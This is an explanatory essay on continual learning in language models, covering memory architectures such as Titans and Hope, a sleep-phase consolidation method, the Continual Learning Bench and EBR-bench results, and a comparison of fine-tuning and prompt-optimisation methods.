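M is the memory network's weights. The gradient ∇ℓ measures surprise. It is large when the memory recalls something far from the actual value, as with the clinics, and close to zero when the text repeats something already stored. S carries some of the surprise forward, because the explanation that follows a surprising sentence may be worth storing even if it is unsurprising. The fraction α sets how much the old contents fade. The model computes all three rates from the current token, so it can clear much of the memory when the subject changes. If α and η are zero and M is a matrix, the rule reduces to the delta rule.

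In the main version, the model reads in segments. Before each segment, it queries the memory and puts the retrieved content in front of it, so that attention can use both.

The largest Titans model had 760 million parameters and trained on 30 billion tokens. It averaged 52.5 per cent on eight tests of language and common sense, compared with 48.6 for a transformer and 51.4 for the best hybrid with Gated DeltaNet. In the hardest needle test, with 16,000 tokens, Titans found 95 per cent of the items, while three other compact-memory designs found none. That comparison left out full attention, the strongest method for such tests. Removing any one of the forgetting, the carried-over surprise or the nonlinear memory lowered long-context accuracy by five to seven points, so these additions to the delta rule helped.

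Google released no code with the paper. Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, rebuilt the design at a small scale and got mixed results. When they used it to recommend films, the memory raised the ranking score from 0.34 to 0.44, but an older model without such a memory reached 0.45. To test whether the memory could keep learning after training, they froze everything else and updated only the memory on news articles for 50 passes. Accuracy changed only in the fourth decimal place, and with further passes it slowly fell. They suspect that the frozen layers kept producing keys and values that no longer suited the changing memory. Their models were tiny and read chunks of 32 to 128 tokens, so a larger one may behave differently, but the result suggests that a memory that helps within a text may not also accumulate skill.

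### Parts that learn at different speeds

In the terms of *Nested Learning*, by three of the same Google researchers and a fourth, an ordinary transformer has components at two extremes. Attention adapts to every token and retains nothing afterwards, and the feed-forward blocks retain everything from training and never adapt. Their Hope model fills the space between with a chain of feed-forward blocks, each of which has its own update interval C:

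θ ← θ − Σ ηₜ∇L(θ; xₜ) after every C tokens, with no change in between

where the sum runs over the last C tokens. With intervals of 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 tokens, a text of 100,000 tokens would change the fastest block 100 times, the middle one 20 times and the slowest 10 times. The fast block can pick up a detail from the last page, while the slow one changes only in response to what a longer stretch of text has in common. Hope also replaces attention with a version of Titans that learns how to adjust its own keys, values and learning rates as it reads.

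According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, the largest Hope model built from scratch had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. It beat transformers and Titans at language modelling and common-sense questions, but transformers were better at recall. A second version kept attention and put the chain of blocks into an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which then trained on another 15 billion tokens.

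The most interesting test of the second kind of model uses Manchu and Kalamang, two languages the model hardly knew. The model reads material on one and then the other, and has to translate both into English. With in-context learning alone, its translations fell back almost to the level they were at before it had read anything. With three update speeds, it translated nearly as well as when it had studied each language separately. This result supports the idea better than most of the other results because translation is closer to a skill than finding a planted sentence is. However, the test covers only two languages and comes straight after the reading.

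### Consolidating memories in a sleep phase

A fast block loses its contents when it updates, and a slow block that keeps absorbing them eventually overwrites its own. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, address this by stopping the input from time to time and moving knowledge into new weights. Before a fast block updates, the model goes through three steps:

1. It computes the block's new weights but doesn't apply them yet.
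2. It makes a copy of itself with those new weights and adds a small trainable module, similar to a LoRA adapter, to the next slower block. It trains only this module, until the copy answers like the model did before the update.
3. It applies the update, keeps the new module and clears older modules from the fast block.

The training in the second step maximises

(1 − α) × r − α × D

where D is the distance between the probabilities that the old model and the copy give to each token, and r rewards the copy for completing the old model's sentences in nearly the same words or with the same meaning. α sets the balance.

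A second phase, "dreaming", extends SEAL, the method in which a model writes its own training notes. The model generates practice texts about recent material, sometimes using a randomly chosen, unrelated part of its network to encourage new combinations. It fine-tunes copies of itself on the most promising texts and learns to write more texts like those that improved a copy's score.

| Test | Before | Best alternative | Sleep |
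|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition maths | 73.8 | 76.6, self-distillation | 79.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 68.1 | 68.1, GRPO | 69.0 |
| HMMT 2025, competition maths | 42.4 | 45.1, self-distillation | 46.1 |
| Questions on 200 passages, text removed | 31.9 | 43.2, SEAL | 46.2 |
| Eight visual puzzles | 0 | 72.5, SEAL | 80 |

The maths results are for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the largest size tested. Each year's AIME has 30 problems across two papers, so the 2.6-point lead in the first row is less than one problem, although averaging over 16 attempts makes the figure steadier. The puzzle score counts five attempts at each of eight puzzles, so the lead over SEAL is three attempts out of 40. Without the dreaming phase, the score on the 200 passages drops from 46.2 to 36.2, so most of the gain there comes from writing good practice material, which earlier methods also do, rather than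 from moving knowledge between fast and slow blocks.

Hope with sleep also stayed accurate up to 10 million tokens on BABILong, which hides several related facts in a long text, while GPT-4 failed beyond 128,000 to 256,000 tokens. But Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues had fine-tuned Hope on the benchmark's training tasks, and all the small models did much worse without fine-tuning.

The added modules take up space. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues suggest reserving the weights in advance and activating some at each sleep, so a model could learn through only as many sleeps as its designers had provided for, unless it cleared old modules or grew. Their experiments are too short to show how a model would behave after a year of nightly sleeps.

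### What remains when the input ends

Feng and colleagues restore the original weights at the end of each document so that one text doesn't leak into the next. Tandon and colleagues also start every test text from the same weights. *ATLAS* (2025), a later design from the Titans group, notes that typically no learning or skill carries over once the memory is cleared, and prefers the term "test time memorization" for that reason. *Continual Learning Exam* requires changes made by test-time training to persist, and by that standard none of these three designs has yet shown continual learning. The sleep framework has a better claim, since its model answers questions about passages it can no longer see.

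The update rules don't require the weights to be reset. In Tandon and colleagues' 760-million-parameter model, 88 million weights change during reading. At two bytes each, a provider could save them in 176 MB per customer and reload them the next day. Tandon and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a robot's control program improved much more when its weights carried over than when they were reset. But language models of this kind are trained to adapt to one text from one particular set of starting weights. After fifty texts, the weights may have drifted to values from which the model adapts badly. An experimenter could test this by having a model read six months of a firm's corrected invoices, clearing its context but keeping its changed weights, and then asking it to write new invoices.

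Another gap is scale, since the largest model in any of these tests has 14 billion parameters. Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model that is far larger, uses a form of the delta rule, the simplest learner in this family. But it uses the rule as a more efficient kind of attention, whose state lasts only for the current input. There is no public evidence that any leading model uses the more ambitious designs, though one may do so unannounced, since companies rarely publish their architectures. According to the essay on the continual learning overhang, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, has mentioned Titans as something that future Gemini models could incorporate. In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework*, which presented the sleep phase to a wider audience, still described current models as largely static once deployed.

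### Too few records of anyone learning

A different objection is that the architectures may already be good enough and lack only the right training. Developers train them on books, PDF files and short texts joined together. These texts rarely show someone trying a task, failing, getting feedback and doing better. The outer loop can train a model to learn only in ways that help it predict its training texts. With a novel, it helps to learn the characters' names and the author's style. On this view, Titans might be able to learn from a manager's corrections, but nobody has trained it on anything like them.

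Tandon and colleagues' experience fits the first half of this. They found that most web texts longer than 128,000 tokens were of low quality, so they switched to books for the long-context stage, and their model learned to predict those.

One remedy is to collect or commission records of people and models improving at their work, which large companies could afford. Another is reinforcement learning on tasks that a model can do well only by learning along the way, although this takes a lot of compute and needs rewards that the model can't game. A third is to build the tendency to learn into the architecture. The end-to-end method goes furthest here, because the model fine-tunes itself on whatever it reads.

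Companies could also use the sessions of deployed models, which are full of errors and corrections. These would show a model what to learn about a particular firm. The objection is about an earlier stage, when the model learns how to learn, but old sessions could help there too if they include a later attempt at the same kind of task. A simple test, in principle, would be to train two copies of one architecture on equally long texts, one on books and the other on work logs with failures and later successes, and then give both a new job with feedback. If only the second copy improves, the problem was a lack of suitable training data.

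### Continual backpropagation

Sutton and Javed would not confine learning to one component, or divide a model's life into training, reading and sleep. In their view all the weights should keep learning for as long as the system runs. Ordinary training can't do this indefinitely, because a network that has learned for a long time may lose its plasticity. Continual backpropagation, the algorithm they favour, adds one operation to ordinary gradient descent. It keeps a running score for each unit in the network:

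u ← ηu + (1 − η) × |h| × Σ|w|

where h is the unit's current output, the w are the weights through which it influences the next layer, and η here sets how slowly the score changes. At intervals the algorithm replaces a very small share of the units with the lowest scores. A replacement gets random incoming weights, as at the start of training, and outgoing weights of zero, so it doesn't disturb the network's answers at first. The algorithm also protects it for a while, to give it time to become useful.

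Titans and Hope learn in training how to update their weights, and those weights adapt to the present text from a good starting point. Continual backpropagation has no such preparation. It keeps introducing new random units, which gradient descent then trains. This makes it more general, but probably much slower to learn from a single correction.

According to the Sequoia Capital podcast's summary, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind this algorithm. But the algorithm mainly addresses the other problem, loss of plasticity, and could still cause forgetting. If a firm had no hospital customers for a year, the units that handle hospital invoices would rarely be active, their scores would fall, and the algorithm might recycle them just before a hospital placed an order. Even the benefit for plasticity is uncertain in language models, because idle units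 didn't explain the decline in all of Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' models. Replacing those units may fix only part of it.

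## Do models improve with practice, and which methods help?

Models that learn while they read are still small research models, so evidence about practice in leading models comes from systems with fixed weights, which keep their experience in the context or in notes. Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how much these systems improve, and a separate study compares notes and prompts with training the weights on a much smaller model.

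### Six domains with something to discover

Rising or high scores are weak evidence that a model learns from practice, because later tasks may be easier and a strong model may not need practice. Asawa and colleagues designed Continual Learning Bench to avoid both problems. Each of its six domains contains patterns that recur across tasks and that a model can't know from training but can gradually discover through experience. Two or three specialists reviewed each domain to check that it resembled real work and that a system with memory should do better than one without.

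| Domain | Length of the sequence | What a system can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes in two Python projects | 19 bugs | Where the main code and the tests are |
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Which channels are in use, including temporarily silent ones |
| Survival with an invented disease | 20 datasets | Which traits predict survival across studies |
| Questions about a database | 40 questions | What the cryptic tables and columns mean |
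| Poker | 120 hands | How three opponents with fixed strategies play |
| Furniture sales | 12 yearly forecasts | How fast sales grow by product and city |

Several domains change partway through. After the twentieth database question, for example, a migration adds a new price column for electronics without removing the outdated one, and renames a table. A system that keeps relying on what it learned earlier will give wrong answers.

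The domains use different scales, from forecast errors to poker winnings. To compare them, Asawa and colleagues divide each system's gain by the room it had for improvement:

normalised gain = (r₁ − r₀) / (r_max − r₀)

Here r₁ is the average score with access to past experience, r₀ the average without it, and r_max the highest score possible.

In the database domain, a system may run up to 15 exploratory queries before it answers. A correct answer scores 1 minus the share of the queries used, and a wrong answer scores 0. Suppose the question is how many verified purchases there are in electronics. A system that has already learned that the table g2_reviews holds the reviews and the column vrf marks verified purchases needs one query and scores 0.93. A system that needs three queries because it has to find this out scores 0.80. Over all 40 questions, Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude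 Sonnet 4.6, averaged 0.551 with its history and 0.205 without. Its normalised gain is (0.551 − 0.205) / (1 − 0.205), or about 44 per cent of the possible improvement.

Asawa and colleagues tested twelve systems, almost all of them five times. The simplest kept the whole history in the context. Claude Code did the same but compacted the conversation when it grew long. Three others had a dedicated memory. Mem0 extracts short memories after every step and retrieves the ten most relevant, the notepad holds notes that the model rewrites, and ACE maintains a playbook of lessons. The table shows normalised gain as a percentage, calculated from the published totals for each domain.

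| Domain | Full context, Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | Full context, GPT-5.4 | Mem0, GPT-5.4 | Notepad, GPT-5.4 | ACE, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes | 23 | 6 | 7 | 27 | 6 | 18 |
| Radio monitoring | 24 | 35 | 38 | 20 | 17 | 0 |
| Disease survival | 7 | −13 | −2 | −3 | −48 | 13 |
| Database | 25 | 44 | 24 | 36 | 19 | 7 |
| Poker | 3 | 7 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Furniture sales | 71 | 65 | 57 | 42 | 53 | 13 |
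| Average | 25.4 | 23.9 | 20.1 | 20.2 | 7.8 | 8.6 |

Sonnet 4.6 with full context had the highest average gain, at 25.4 per cent of the possible improvement. With GPT-5.4, full context had a higher average gain than the notepad and ACE, which was also the most expensive system at about $63 for a full run, but the same average gain as Mem0. Asawa and colleagues' conclusion that plain context beats dedicated memory therefore doesn't hold for Mem0 with that model. Mem0 did better than full context on bug fixes and the database, where a few stable facts help a lot, and worse on radio monitoring and furniture sales, where the old data themselves are useful.

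By late November 2026, Asawa and colleagues had revised the scores on the public leaderboard but had added no newer models. Full context and Claude Code, both with Sonnet 4.6, now tie at 24.1 per cent. Mem0 scores 22.4 per cent and full context with GPT-5.4 scores 18.9. In the original results, these last two had margins of error of 6 and 9 points, so their order could easily change again.

### How much of the gain is learning

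Furniture sales account for almost half of the leading system's average. In that domain, a system gets one store's sales for one year and can no longer access the files from previous years. A system with a history can therefore fit its forecast to several years of data from several stores, while the same system without one has only a single year. Keeping old data is useful at work too, but it is closer to maintaining a good archive than to getting better at forecasting.

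The disease results are probably too noisy to interpret. Asawa and colleagues ran each system only once without its history, and their margins of error leave out the uncertainty in that run. Five of the systems use GPT-5.4 and differ mainly in their memory method, so they should score similarly without a history. In the disease domain, those scores range from 0.38 to 1.38 out of a possible 3.24. The notepad system scored highest without its history, possibly by luck, and this produced its gain of −48 per cent. Its average gain over the other five domains is 19 per cent, not far below the 24 per cent for full context.

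More capable models didn't always learn more. Claude Opus 4.7, a larger model than Sonnet 4.6, gained 19.5 per cent with full context. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.2 per cent, while the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash gained 16.4 per cent. Gain is measured against each model's own starting point, so a model can learn a lot and still score lower than one that learns little. The normalised formula already allows for a strong start, so a strong start alone doesn't explain these differences.

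Asawa and colleagues also split the gain into two parts. One part comes from the first task after each change, such as the first hand against a new poker opponent, when a system has only older experience to use. The other comes from the tasks that follow, when it has fresh feedback. ACE and GPT-5.4 with full context both gained almost nothing on the first tasks. They adapted to each new situation but carried little over from earlier ones. Sonnet 4.6 with the notepad carried over the most but adapted less well to new information.

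Two transcripts show what goes wrong. In one, an agent decided that its last furniture forecast had been too high for New York and predicted flat sales of a king-size bed, about 230 a year. Its score fell from 0.945 to 0.936. It then decided that it had been too low and predicted that sales would climb from 321 to 580 within four years. The agent needed to learn the long-run growth rate, but it twice abandoned that rate in response to one year's feedback. In the other transcript, an agent had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients. The current dataset lacked the variables that define 28 of these groups, though earlier datasets had contained them. The agent decided that those groups didn't apply and submitted the same three figures for all 28.

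In both cases the agent had the relevant experience but drew the wrong conclusion from it or didn't use it, so a longer context window would not have helped. The benchmark's sequences are fairly short, and because none of the twelve systems changes its weights, it can't yet compare practice in context with practice that trains the model.

### A board game, ten times over

Epoch AI's EBR-bench gives a model more to remember. It uses Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. Few people play the game, so models are unlikely to have memorised it in training. It also requires almost no spatial reasoning.

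Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a test in which a model plays the first five in-game days ten times. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours. The first eight are practice, and the score is the better result from the last two, out of 21 objectives that the model has to discover for itself. The model can look up the rules and the cards. By default, the software compacts the model's context when it reaches 250,000 tokens, so the model has to write specific lessons in its notes to keep them.

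Models compact their context several times in each playthrough, so ten playthroughs must take several million tokens. Even a million-token window can't hold that full history of practice, whereas in Continual Learning Bench some systems can keep everything in context.

In the first results, from Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed flat over 30 playthroughs. Models had improved over the previous year, but only in their starting scores.

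Much of the models' trouble came from a rule called fatigue. Damage removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round this way and gets 15 rounds in a day. A random player loses 3.5 and gets about five rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 and got fewer than eight. Thirty playthroughs give plenty of evidence that fatigue matters, but the models kept pursuing objectives and ignoring the threats around them.

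The models also experimented too little. Players build their own deck, and a player with the best deck may score twice as many objectives as one with the worst. Epoch AI counts 32 basic types of deck. Every model spent at least half of its practice on a single type, and at least one model never tried a second.

To test whether the notes were the problem, Epoch AI gave the models a strategy guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of. The models completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives but still played far below expert level. A later guide that recommended a specific deck and gave step-by-step instructions helped more. Better notes could have raised the scores, but the July models also had trouble acting on good advice.

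### Learning scores since July

From late July, Epoch AI measured learning by comparing two kinds of run. A long run has eight practice games followed by two scored games, while a short run has only the two scored games. The learning score is a model's best scored result in the long run minus its best in the short run. For example, a model that completes 9 and 12 objectives after practice, and 6 and 7 without it, has a learning score of 5 (12 minus 7). This score is much like the gain in Continual Learning Bench.

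At the end of July, models' learning scores were either indistinguishable from zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives after practice in one experimental setting, and other leading models completed two to three more. Most recently, Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. This presumably excludes Opus 5.5 because its five-objective gain came from a single setting.

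These models learned through notes and compaction summaries, and their weights stayed the same between playthroughs. The July models also had notes and summaries but learned nothing from them. That is a large change for one year, and it counts against the view that models can't learn a complex skill through text. But the game has 21 definite objectives and the same rules in every playthrough, while an employee's job has neither definite objectives nor fixed rules.

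Other tests suggest that newer models learn faster. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Those games are short enough for a model to work out within one session. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* gives agents long tasks with plenty of feedback. On 18 tasks where successive models started from similar scores, models released up to May 2026 improved significantly faster over two hours than those from September 2025. Part of that difference may not be learning, since an agent that works faster also gets more done in two hours.

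### One card and thirteen people

GPT-6 Astra's first results on EBR-bench were much higher than any earlier model's. According to Epoch AI's author page for Benjamin Ou, Astra got a perfect score in over half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which lets a player avoid much of the fatigue and travel that make the game hard. Earlier models had used the card too, but none had fully exploited it. Epoch AI banned the card in September and tested several other models with and without it. Their scores didn't change significantly, so the older results should still be comparable.

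The best human player used the same card, and Epoch AI accepts that this is a legitimate way to win. It banned the card because it wanted to measure broad skill at the game rather than the discovery of a single trick. We can't tell from a perfect final score whether Astra discovered the trick during practice and wrote it down, which could be a good example of learning, or spotted it while reading the cards before its first game, which would be no evidence of learning.

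For the human comparison, Epoch AI recruited 15 people in July and August 2026, and two dropped out. Participants played for up to 60 hours through a text interface much like the models', and earned $30 an hour plus bonuses for high scores. The best of them completed all 21 objectives. Leading models now score above the median participant on average and occasionally match the best.

The comparison "almost as much as humans" is based on 13 volunteers playing one game. They came from the personal and professional networks of the benchmark's creators, and some already knew the game, so they aren't a random sample of beginners. Epoch AI also calculates learning differently for people than for models. A person can't forget the game and start again, so the human learning score compares each person's final games with their first two. Those first games didn't count, and a player who used them to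 explore would seem to learn more than they did. Epoch AI read the transcripts and found that people made an earnest effort from the start, so this distortion is probably small.

### What the auditors criticised

Generality Labs, which audits benchmarks, reviewed the first version of EBR-bench in July under a contract with Epoch AI. It called the game "extremely well constructed" as a test, but said that as a test of continual learning it "frustrates and weakens itself through under-eliciting", meaning that a better set-up might have brought out learning that the benchmark missed.

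The auditors noticed that the agents filled their notes with anecdotes instead of strategies and left contradictions in them. They suggested making the agents reorganise their notes regularly, warning them before each compaction, and giving them many more playthroughs. They also suggested using the same compaction method for every model, and running the test without notes or compaction to see how much each contributes. Epoch AI replied that its learning score, introduced a few days before the review, comes close to this last test because the short runs involve far fewer notes and compactions. It declined most of the other suggestions because it wants to know how well models manage their own notes with the tools customers have. It tried runs of 18 playthroughs but dropped them because the extra practice had little effect.

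Both positions are reasonable because they answer different questions. An engineer who wants to know what a model could learn in a good harness should side with the auditors. The harness had a large effect on ARC-AGI-3, which suggests that a good one could make a considerable difference. But a harness that organises the notes would hide the model's own skill at organising them, which seems to have improved since July.

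### More working context helped one model out of five

EBR-bench also provides a rare direct test of context length. In August, Epoch AI ran five models with two compaction thresholds, 250,000 tokens and about 90 per cent of each model's full window (roughly 900,000 tokens). The weights, the game and the note-taking stayed the same.

| Model | Change in score with the larger working context | In objectives |
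|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | +11.9 points | +2.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −3.4 | −0.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −4.3 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | −13.3 | −2.8 |

The three smallest differences may be chance. GPT-5.5 clearly did worse with more context, and Fable 5 clearly did better. Only the Fable series benefited significantly from more than 250,000 tokens, and Epoch AI now runs every other model at that length.

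A larger working context holds more of the recent moves, but most are irrelevant to the current turn, and the model has to find the few that matter. The model also compacts its context less often, which may give it fewer occasions to write down what it has learned. Either could explain why GPT-5.5 did worse. It is unclear why Fable 5 did better. It may just be better at using long contexts, in which case the benefit of length depends on a skill that the other four models lacked.

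Neither setting in the comparison holds the full history. A window of 900,000 tokens fits perhaps one or two of a model's ten playthroughs. A window of ten million tokens might fit all ten and make notes much less important, but nobody has tried this.

### Eight methods on one small model

Neither benchmark includes systems that train their weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* does, but on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, run without step-by-step reasoning. The study compares eight methods:

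- GEPA and ACE improve the text given to the model.
- Supervised fine-tuning and SDFT train the weights on supplied answers.
- GRPO and SDPO train the weights on the model's own attempts.
- Cartridges compress the material into a small trained cache.
- In-place test-time training updates some weights while the model reads, and in this study resets them after each input.

A model goes through several stages in a fixed order, and after each stage it takes the tests for all of them. Two measures summarise the results. Let R(i, k) be the score on task k after stage i, with stage 0 meaning before any training, and let K be the number of stages. Then

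backward transfer = [Σ (R(K, k) − R(k, k))] / (K − 1), for k from 1 to K − 1

forward transfer = [Σ (R(k − 1, k) − R(0, k))] / (K − 1), for k from 2 to K

Backward transfer is the average change in a task's score between the end of its own training and the end of the whole sequence. It is negative if the model forgets. Forward transfer is the average improvement on a task before the model has trained on it. In this invented example, a model trains on invoices, then contracts, then tax questions:

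| | Invoices | Contracts | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| After invoices | 60 | 35 | 50 |
| After contracts | 55 | 60 | 52 |
| After tax | 50 | 45 | 70 |

By the end, the model's score has fallen from 60 to 50 on invoices and from 60 to 45 on contracts, so backward transfer averages −12.5. Before the model trained on each task, its score had already risen from 30 to 35 on contracts and from 50 to 52 on tax, so forward transfer averages 3.5.

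### New domains and changed facts

The first experiment covered software tool use, then financial questions, then biology, with 500 training examples for each. SDFT was the only method that finished at or above the untrained model's score on all three tests, and SDPO came close. GEPA learned the financial questions quickly and raised the score by almost 40 per cent, but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. ACE did much the same, though slightly less severely. Scores for Cartridges and in-place test-time training stayed flat or fell.

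The forgetting in GEPA and ACE is less serious than it looks. The experiment keeps rewriting a single prompt, but in practice an engineer could save the financial prompt and reuse it for financial questions, which is impossible with overwritten weights. The scoring also gives no credit for a correct answer in the wrong format, and each of the three tests requires a different format. Some of the measured forgetting may therefore be correct financial answers written in the format of the biology test.

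In the second experiment, the models had to learn facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, and retain facts that had not changed. GEPA did best on the changed facts, scoring 0.24 out of 1 in the last stage, but it had an advantage because it selected its prompts by their score on validation questions about changed facts. Its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT struggled to learn the new facts, and its score on unchanged ones halved from 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO was the only weight-training method that improved on changed facts without scoring lower on unchanged ones.

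Much of this damage disappeared in a cleaner version of the test. Many Wikipedia edits only reformat or reorder something, so they contain no new fact to learn. The researchers removed these edits and gave partial credit for partly right answers, which had originally scored nothing. SDFT and SDPO then lost no significant amount of what the model already knew, but SDFT and ordinary fine-tuning didn't learn the changed facts. GRPO and SDPO did a little better, rising to about 0.22 in the last stage, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model. The cleaner result is more credible, and it suggests that the main difficulty on this test was learning new facts rather than keeping old ones.

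### Slow drift and an agent's own traces

In the third experiment, the model has no clear rule to learn. It reads a company's annual filing and predicts whether the company's shares will rise or fall over the next 30 days. It trains on filings from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and after each year the experiment measures how well the model predicts share movements from later years' filings. Before training, the model is right about half the time.

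SDFT reached about 62 per cent on later years by the end of the sequence. Cartridges were the steadiest, at 55 to 58 per cent on both past and future years. GRPO, GEPA and ACE got worse at predicting later years, though ACE did fit past years better. GRPO rewards correct predictions, but many correct predictions of share prices are lucky guesses, so the training reinforces bad reasoning as readily as good reasoning. GEPA filled its prompt with general financial advice that wasn't specific to any year.

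There is reason to be cautious about the 62 per cent figure. Each year has 50 test filings, and by the end of the sequence only one later year is left to test on. Guessing would get 25 of 50 right on average, and getting 31 that way isn't unusual. A model that had merely come to favour one answer would also do well in a year when most shares moved that way.

In the last experiment, the agent's actions change its environment. It carries out chains of steps in a copy of Gmail, where each step depends on earlier ones, such as creating a label, renaming it and then applying the renamed label to an email. The researchers tried only two methods, each on a different model. An ACE playbook raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success on three-step chains from 32 to 47 per cent. An 8-billion-parameter model failed every chain of three or more steps until supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's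 successful attempts brought it to 40 per cent. Even then, it completed only 7 per cent of ten-step chains.

This experiment can't show which method is better. ACE had no separate set of test chains, so its score may partly reflect practice on the same ones. The smaller model learned by imitating a stronger agent rather than from its own mistakes, which is closer to ordinary training than to learning on the job. The experiment also offers a small result about context length. Without any learning, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with a window of a million tokens, completed 7 per cent of the three-step Gmail chains, while DeepSeek-V3.2, with a window of 128,000, completed 30 per cent.

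### Length, notes and weight updates

Test results are most consistent on context length. When the whole history fits in the window, keeping all of it works at least as well as most ways of condensing it. When it doesn't fit, adding a few hundred thousand tokens to the window helps little unless the model is good at using them. It is still unclear whether a window large enough for the entire history would help, which matters most for jobs that last months.

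Note quality has a larger effect than the results for memory systems suggest. On Continual Learning Bench, one of ACE and Mem0 gained more than twice as much as the other when both ran on the same model. On EBR-bench, learning scores rose from zero to several objectives as the models changed, while the method stayed nearly the same. So both the design of the memory and the model writing the notes matter. The newest models on Continual Learning Bench's leaderboard are from spring 2026, before most of the improvement on EBR-bench, so the leaderboard's ranking of memory systems may already be out of date.

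There is less evidence about weight updates. On Qwen3-8B, training that stays close to the model's earlier behaviour worked best for learning several skills in sequence, while GRPO was better at replacing facts. No method was best in every case, and several of the differences are small enough to be chance, since most of the tests have 50 to 130 questions.

The ranking may not hold for larger models or with reasoning switched on, as *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* warns. Text-based methods like GEPA and ACE depend on how well a model can explain its own mistakes, which small models do badly. Shenfeld and colleagues found that SDFT also works better in larger models. The evidence on whether larger models forget more or less is mixed. Larger models would probably improve the results of both the text-based methods and SDFT, but it is hard to guess from results on one small model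 by how much, or which would benefit more.

The study also had to adapt some methods. Its SDFT teacher is the model from the previous stage, not a copy that has seen an expert's answer. This teacher pulls the model towards its old behaviour and helps it less with anything new, which alone might explain why SDFT was so stable and learned so few new facts. The study's SDPO compares pairs of better and worse answers, without the written feedback used in Hübotter and colleagues' version. Each stage had only about 16 training steps, which may have been too few for some methods.

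The amount of experience differs even more than the size of the models. Each weight-training method had 500 examples per stage, while a model playing Earthborne Rangers has eight practice games and the furniture forecaster gets 12 scores in total. Someone could run a large open-weight model on Continual Learning Bench and train a small adapter after every few tasks. Asawa and colleagues invite such entries. But current weight-training methods would first have to learn something useful from a dozen examples, which models can already do to some extent from their context.

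## What has driven recent gains, and what else could be the bottleneck?

Leading models became far more capable between mid-2025 and December 2026, although as far as we know their weights stayed fixed while people used them. Companies got these gains by replacing the models every few months, so fixed weights haven't prevented rapid progress from one release to the next. To judge what a model loses by not learning during use, we need to know what the new releases did better, and why.

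### How far models advanced

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's o3-pro held the record in June 2025 with 147.5, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 held it a year later with 162.5. The record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, nearly six points higher than if the record had risen at that rate from Fable 5's score.

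Some mathematics tests are no longer informative. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, OpenAI lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.0 per cent and its September successor, GPT-6 Astra, at 97.6. Astra also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart. The best bound had been 246 for more than a decade, until a mathematician recently lowered it to 240. Live Science reported in September that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. If each agent filled a million-token window once, together they handled about ten billion tokens, far more than any one agent could hold in its context. The agents presumably passed results to one another as text.

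The research group METR measures how long a task an AI agent can complete, where length is the time the task takes a person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, has a time horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast episode with METR's David Rein. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original plot. Extrapolating three more doublings at that rate gives a horizon of about 39 hours by November 2026. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

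### Pretraining

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Its loss on a text of n tokens is

L = −(1/n) Σₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37 per cent for the right token, and a loss of 0.76 to 47 per cent. Reinforcement learning comes later and doesn't affect this figure, so the loss helps to separate the two stages.

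*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), a November post by OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the company's pretraining losses. They were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce major results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted a line with one bend to the data. In that fit, the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

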